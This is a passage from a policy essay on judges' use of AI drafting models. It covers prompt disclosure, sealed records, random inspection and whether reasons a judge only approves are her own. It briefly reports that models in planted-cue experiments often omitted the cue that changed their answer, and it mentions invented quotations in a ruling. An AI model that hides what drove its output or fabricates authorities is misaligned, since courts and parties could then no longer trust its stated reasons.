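India's draft forbids any use of AI that may compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations. Colombia's Article 10 requires disclosure of the prompts and states no exception for deliberations. A judge who used a model to test her provisional view could hardly satisfy both. Colombia's rule is riskier because it may discourage judges from testing their views this way, which is the most careful way to use a model. Prompts may also contain sensitive facts about children, patients or victims, which a court would have to remove before disclosing the prompts.

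Confidentiality is a weaker argument when the judge uses a commercial service, because she has already sent her thoughts to a company that may store them. It would be strange if the company could read the record but an appeal court could not. A court that runs its own system has a better claim to secrecy.

A court could keep a record without publishing it, by storing the prompts, the model's output, any note the judge made beforehand and the final text under seal until the time for appeals had passed. An appeal court could order the record opened if a party pointed to something specific, such as a precedent that did not exist. A judge who was not hearing the appeal could read it first and release only the relevant parts. In Sincelejo, such a record might have shown where the false quotations came from.

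The weakness of this arrangement is that a party needs a sign of trouble before she can ask, and a well-written, one-sided draft doesn't give her one. Random inspection would help. If a share *f* of a court's rulings break the rules and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one bad ruling is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of rulings broke the rules, a sample of 60 would include at least one violation about 95% of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise it, and they would find nothing if the clerk had used an AI tool on his own phone. The inspectors should be other judges, because a court administrator who reads judges' prompts could put pressure on those judges. They should check whether the required steps took place and leave the merits to appeal courts.

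A court's software could also log how long a judge had a draft open and which citations she followed. Many judges would dislike this, with some reason, because it resembles surveillance. India's draft bans the use of AI systems to monitor judges continuously, although a simple log needs no AI. Such a log would be better evidence that a judge did not review a draft than that she did. A judge who had a forty-page draft open for three minutes before signing it, and had not read it anywhere else, did not review it, but a judge who had it open for an hour may not have been reading it.

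## Whether reasons a judge only approves are the judge's own

Suppose a court's log shows that a judge had the draft eviction ruling open for an hour, and that she really spent the hour reading it. She found nothing wrong and signed. Most rules on human review would count this as oversight, but a sceptic could still object that the reasons in the ruling aren't hers. The argument goes like this:

- Premise 1: A ruling must state the reasons that actually supported the decision.
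- Premise 2: The reasons in a model's draft need not be what produced the model's answer.
- Premise 3: A judge who is inclined to accept the draft adds no reasons of her own.
- Conclusion: The signed ruling lacks genuine reasons, so the judge's oversight is an illusion.

This argument seems to apply also to rulings that clerks draft and judges sign, and few people think that all those rulings lack reasons. But it is not obvious where the argument goes wrong.

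### Must a ruling state what really moved the judge?

A French statute of 1790 comes close to Premise 1. According to *Reason-Giving in Court Practice* (Cohen, 2012), it required every ruling to include "the reasons that determined the judge". The revolutionaries thought the old courts were corrupt and wanted a way to monitor the new ones.

The reasons that motivate a judge may differ from the reasons that justify her decision. *Understanding Constitutional Reasoning* treats the two as independent, for judges as for everyone else. Suppose a judge rules for a landlord because the tenant reminds her of a lodger who once cheated her, and then writes, correctly, that the tenant owes six months' rent. The unpaid rent may well justify the eviction even though it didn't motivate her ruling.

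*Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman 2008) takes an objection of this kind from the legal theorist Martin Golding. Golding thought it would be unfortunate if a judge did not believe her stated reasons, but "irrelevant to the justifiability of the decision", which depends on how good the reasoning is.

Schwartzman replies that judges are more likely to give good reasons if they believe them. This was a fair assumption in 2008, when an insincere reason usually came from a judge who had doubts about it. It is weaker for a model's draft, because the judge may have no opinion of the draft's reasons, and the model may reason better about the law than the judge does. Schwartzman also replies that people can criticise a decision properly only if they know its actual grounds, and this argument holds up better.

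On this basis, Schwartzman proposes a principle of judicial sincerity with three conditions:

- The judge believes that her reason is sufficient to justify the decision.
- She makes that reason known to the people whom the decision governs.
- She publicly asserts only reasons that she believes are sufficient.

None of these requires the reason to have caused the decision. In one of Schwartzman's examples, a judge on a panel of three thinks either of two grounds would be enough. He prefers one, but his colleagues reject it, so he bases the opinion on the other. He is sincere because he believes what he wrote. The judge who remembers her lodger is sincere too, if she believes that six months' unpaid rent is enough for an eviction. This is awkward for Schwartzman, because nobody can criticise the actual ground of her decision.

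Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, distinguishes judges' duties from an ideal they should aim for. Judges must advance only arguments they believe are valid, avoid deliberately misleading readers, and try to make clear how they could consider their reasons adequate. Judges who withhold other parts of their thinking, even parts that decided the outcome, fall short of the ideal but normally breach no duty.

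On either account, Premise 1 is too strong. A more defensible version would require a ruling to state reasons the judge believes are sufficient.

It would also apply only where a court has to explain itself. A trial judge can overrule a lawyer's objection in one word, and the American Supreme Court almost never explains why it declines a case. Frederick Schauer's *Giving Reasons* (1995), as Fallon describes it, explores why judges must explain themselves only in some contexts. Cohen (2015) argues in *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons* that giving reasons often conflicts with sincerity, efficiency and other values, so judges sometimes do better to give none. A language model saves much of the time needed to write reasons but makes the sincerity problem worse, because a busy court that would once have issued a one-line order can now attach ten pages of reasons that no judge has thought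 about.

Parties want reasons. Schwartzman cites Ruth Bader Ginsburg's account of a rule at the federal appeals court in Washington that promised parties an immediate decision if they gave up a written opinion. In her nearly five years there, no one had accepted the offer. But the parties presumably wanted to know why the court had decided as it did, and a plausible ten-page opinion written by a model might not tell them.

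### The reply that human judges rationalise too

Defenders of AI drafting can say that human judges often fail to state what led them to their decisions. The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s doubted that the rules in a judge's opinion explained much about her decision. Schauer (2008) says many sophisticated lawyers share the realists' view that citations are little more than decoration. This doubt has some support from psychology. According to *Rationalization Is Rational*, people construct reasons for what they have already done, and then often adjust their beliefs to match.

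If judges rationalise their decisions, many rulings they write themselves don't meet the strict standard in Premise 1. That is a good reason to doubt that courts ever met it reliably, but it isn't a reason to think that a model's draft contains the judge's reasons. A standard can still be useful even if people often miss it. Most judges probably lean one way before a trial ends, yet Colombia's Supreme Court was right to worry about a judge who seemed to have decided to convict before closing arguments.

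A judge who rationalises also starts with something of her own, such as a reaction to a witness or a habit formed over hundreds of leases. *Rationalization Is Rational* suggests that inventing reasons for such instincts and habits can be useful because it draws out the information they contain. Suppose the judge distrusted the landlord's story about the boiler without knowing why. While writing, she might realise that his dates didn't fit. If a model drafts the ruling, it has no access to her reaction, so she may sign without finding out what bothered her. But her reaction may have been prejudice, and writing would only have made it look respectable. In that case, the tenant or landlord might have been better off with the model's draft.

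Judges write for appeal courts as well as for the parties. In 2006, Cohen and a colleague interviewed seven judges at a French administrative court that hears challenges to deportation orders. In *Reason-Giving in Court Practice*, Cohen reports that five gave reasons partly to respect the people in front of them and partly to avoid reversal on appeal. The other two each claimed only one of these motives. A senior judge said, "I over-give reasons", which could be for the sake of either audience.

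A model may write better reasons than the judge if the reasons are meant to avoid reversal, but if they are meant to tell a man why France is deporting him, it matters whether anyone decided to deport him for those reasons.

### Does it matter what produced the model's answer?

The experiments with planted cues are good evidence for Premise 2, since models often failed to mention a cue that had changed their answer. In *Artificial intelligence at the bench*, Socol de la Osa and Remolina (2024) quote a more general argument from Yampolskiy. An AI system's decision may depend on billions of factors, so an explanation must either simplify them and lose accuracy, or report them exactly and be too complex to explain anything.

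Simplifying reasons does harm mainly when it leaves out something that would have changed the result. Even a human judge's reasons leave out nearly everything that happened in her brain, and a reason as short as "the tenant owes six months' rent" can be true and the whole basis for a ruling.

A bigger problem for the sceptic is that the argument depends little on Premise 2. If a model were perfectly faithful, its stated reasons would always report what produced its answer. Yet if a judge signed its draft unread, the ruling would accurately explain why the model favoured the landlord, but no judge would have held those reasons. And if a draft's reasons had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, but a judge checked them against the file and decided on that basis, the ruling would contain her reasons.

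Findings about witnesses are an exception. A sentence such as "having heard the tenant, the court finds her evasive" is partly a report of what the judge thought during the hearing. If the judge did not find the tenant evasive then, and signs because the sentence sounds plausible, the sentence is false even if the tenant was evasive.

### Adopting a reason and approving a text

The argument depends mostly on Premise 3, that a judge who accepts a draft adds no reasons of her own. The best objection is that people can have reasons they didn't come up with themselves. A student who follows a proof in a textbook has good reasons to believe the theorem, though somebody else found them. Judges likewise take many of their arguments from lawyers. If a judge reads the draft, understands it and believes it, she seems to satisfy all three of Schwartzman's conditions.

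The sceptic can answer that some students believe the theorem because it was in the book, and would have accepted a false proof just as readily. Given the findings on automation bias, a judge may believe a draft in much the same way.

A judge adopts a reason if she has compared it with the file and the law, believes on that basis that it justifies the result, and would drop it if they didn't support it. She merely approves it if she finds the text fit to issue. She may sincerely believe a reason she has only approved, because a fluent draft can persuade her before she signs. But besides sincerity, Schwartzman requires judges to evaluate the parties' claims and have a "considered view" of how to resolve them, which a judge who merely approves a draft does not have.

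A judge must adopt each reason in a ruling separately. Schwartzman describes a judge whose colleague asks him to sign an opinion that rests on two grounds, one of which he thinks is wrong. The judge agrees with the outcome, but he must ask for a revision or write his own opinion. Similarly, if a model gives unpaid rent and damage to the kitchen as grounds for eviction, and the judge believes only the first, she has to remove the second. She has less excuse than Schwartzman's judge for leaving it in, because she doesn't need a colleague's consent to delete a paragraph.

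Suppose three judges receive the same draft in favour of the landlord.

One judge reworks the model's draft. She notices that it ignores the tenant's argument that the landlord accepted rent after giving notice. She looks up the law, finds that the landlord had reserved his position in writing, and adds a paragraph explaining why the argument fails. If the tenant's lawyer questioned her, she could defend the ruling without reading from it. The reasons are hers, even if the model wrote four-fifths of the words. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) says people expect writing reasons to make judges deliberate more and keep closer to the law, and she gets some of that benefit too.

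Another judge reads the draft, agrees with it and changes nothing. A third finds that it reads well and signs it, but she would have signed an equally fluent draft in the tenant's favor.

One test is whether the judge, given the same file, would also sign an equally fluent draft that favoured the other side. If she would, the draft determined the outcome.

It is hardest to tell whether the reasons are the judge's own when she reads a draft and agrees with it. She may have compared every paragraph with her notes from the hearing and found nothing to change, as should happen when a draft is good. She has adopted the reasons if she would have objected to the tenant's draft because it overlooked the landlord's letter. If she would have agreed with that draft too, she is no different from a judge who signs whatever reads well. The sceptic's argument therefore holds for some judges who accept drafts,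 but it doesn't show that accepting a draft always leaves a ruling without reasons.

The opposite-draft test can be unfair in close cases like those that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, because a sound draft for either side might persuade a conscientious judge. But to reach a considered view she has to compare the two sides, and she can't do that well if she has seen only one of them at its best. If she reads the strongest case for each and still finds them nearly equal, she can at least explain why she chose one. If she chose it only because that was the draft she received, her decision was arbitrary. Schwartzman points out that parties who wanted an arbitrary answer could use a random procedure instead of a court.

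### When the ruling is correct anyway

Suppose the law clearly favours the landlord, and the judge who would have signed either draft happens to receive the right one. The ruling states the law correctly and its reasons are sound. Golding's view implies that the decision is fully justifiable, which seems right as a judgement about the text. An appeal court would probably have no ground for changing it.

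The tenant had argued that the landlord waived his notice by accepting rent, but no judge assessed that argument. The draft may answer it well, but the judge would have been equally content with a draft that accepted it, so she can't be said to have rejected it. The landlord has a complaint too, since he would have lost on the same file if the model had drafted a ruling for the tenant.

The next tenant may also suffer. A judge who holds a reason has some cause to apply it again when the same facts come up, but one who only approved it may sign the opposite ruling a month later without noticing. Cohen (2009), in *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons*, describes one conception of the rule of law that requires the state to act predictably and consistently and to justify what it does. A series of correct rulings could meet that requirement for a while, but only because the model was consistent.

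A harder objection is that the tenants might be better off with a judge who signs everything. If the model is right more often than she is, she will issue fewer wrong rulings by signing every draft than by thinking for herself and sometimes rejecting a good one. This could well be true for some simple kinds of case. But it is an argument for letting a model decide those cases openly, with whatever changes to the law that would need, not for telling the parties that a judge decided.

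### Could an outsider tell the judges apart?

A reader could not tell from the signed rulings alone whether the reasons were each judge's own. One ruling contains an extra paragraph about the accepted rent, but a model could have written that too. Two others are identical, although one judge read the draft and agreed with it and the other would have signed anything.

Fallon notes that outsiders have to infer what a judge believes from publicly available evidence, much as courts infer people's intentions. When a judge approves a model's draft, there would be little such evidence. A saved copy of the draft would show how much she changed but not how much she thought, since she could think hard and still change nothing, or change fifty words without thinking. Questioning her would reveal more, because if she can explain at once why the accepted rent made no difference, she probably considered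 it. But courts don't normally cross-examine judges about their rulings. And with a day's notice, even a judge who had barely thought about the case could study the file, work out a good answer and come to believe it had been her reason all along.

The judge may not know whether she would have signed the opposite draft. She can get some idea by asking the model for one and reading it alongside the case file. She isn't ready to sign either draft until she can explain why one is better.

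Scott Altman, whose work Schwartzman discusses, argues that judges should not examine too closely how they decide, because a mistaken belief that legal rules determine the answer helps restrain them. That worry is reasonable when a judge might conclude that the law never binds her, but it is less serious here, because a judge who fails this test can go back to the file and the law.

A court administration could run the test on a group of judges. It would take a closed case with a clear answer, give half the judges a draft for the landlord and the other half an equally fluent draft for the tenant, and ask each judge to issue a ruling. The draft's influence would be

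influence = P(landlord wins | landlord's draft) − P(landlord wins | tenant's draft)

The influence would be about zero if every judge decided for herself and 1 if they all signed whatever they received. If the landlord wins 95% of the time when judges receive his draft and 25% when they receive the tenant's, the influence is the difference, 0.70. As long as no judge rules against a draft just to resist it, about 70% of the judges would have signed either one. With 50 judges in each group, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 57% and 83%.

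Judges who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than usual, which would make the estimate too low. The result would also describe the judges as a group, so a tenant who lost her home could not tell from it whether the judge in her case would have signed the opposite draft.
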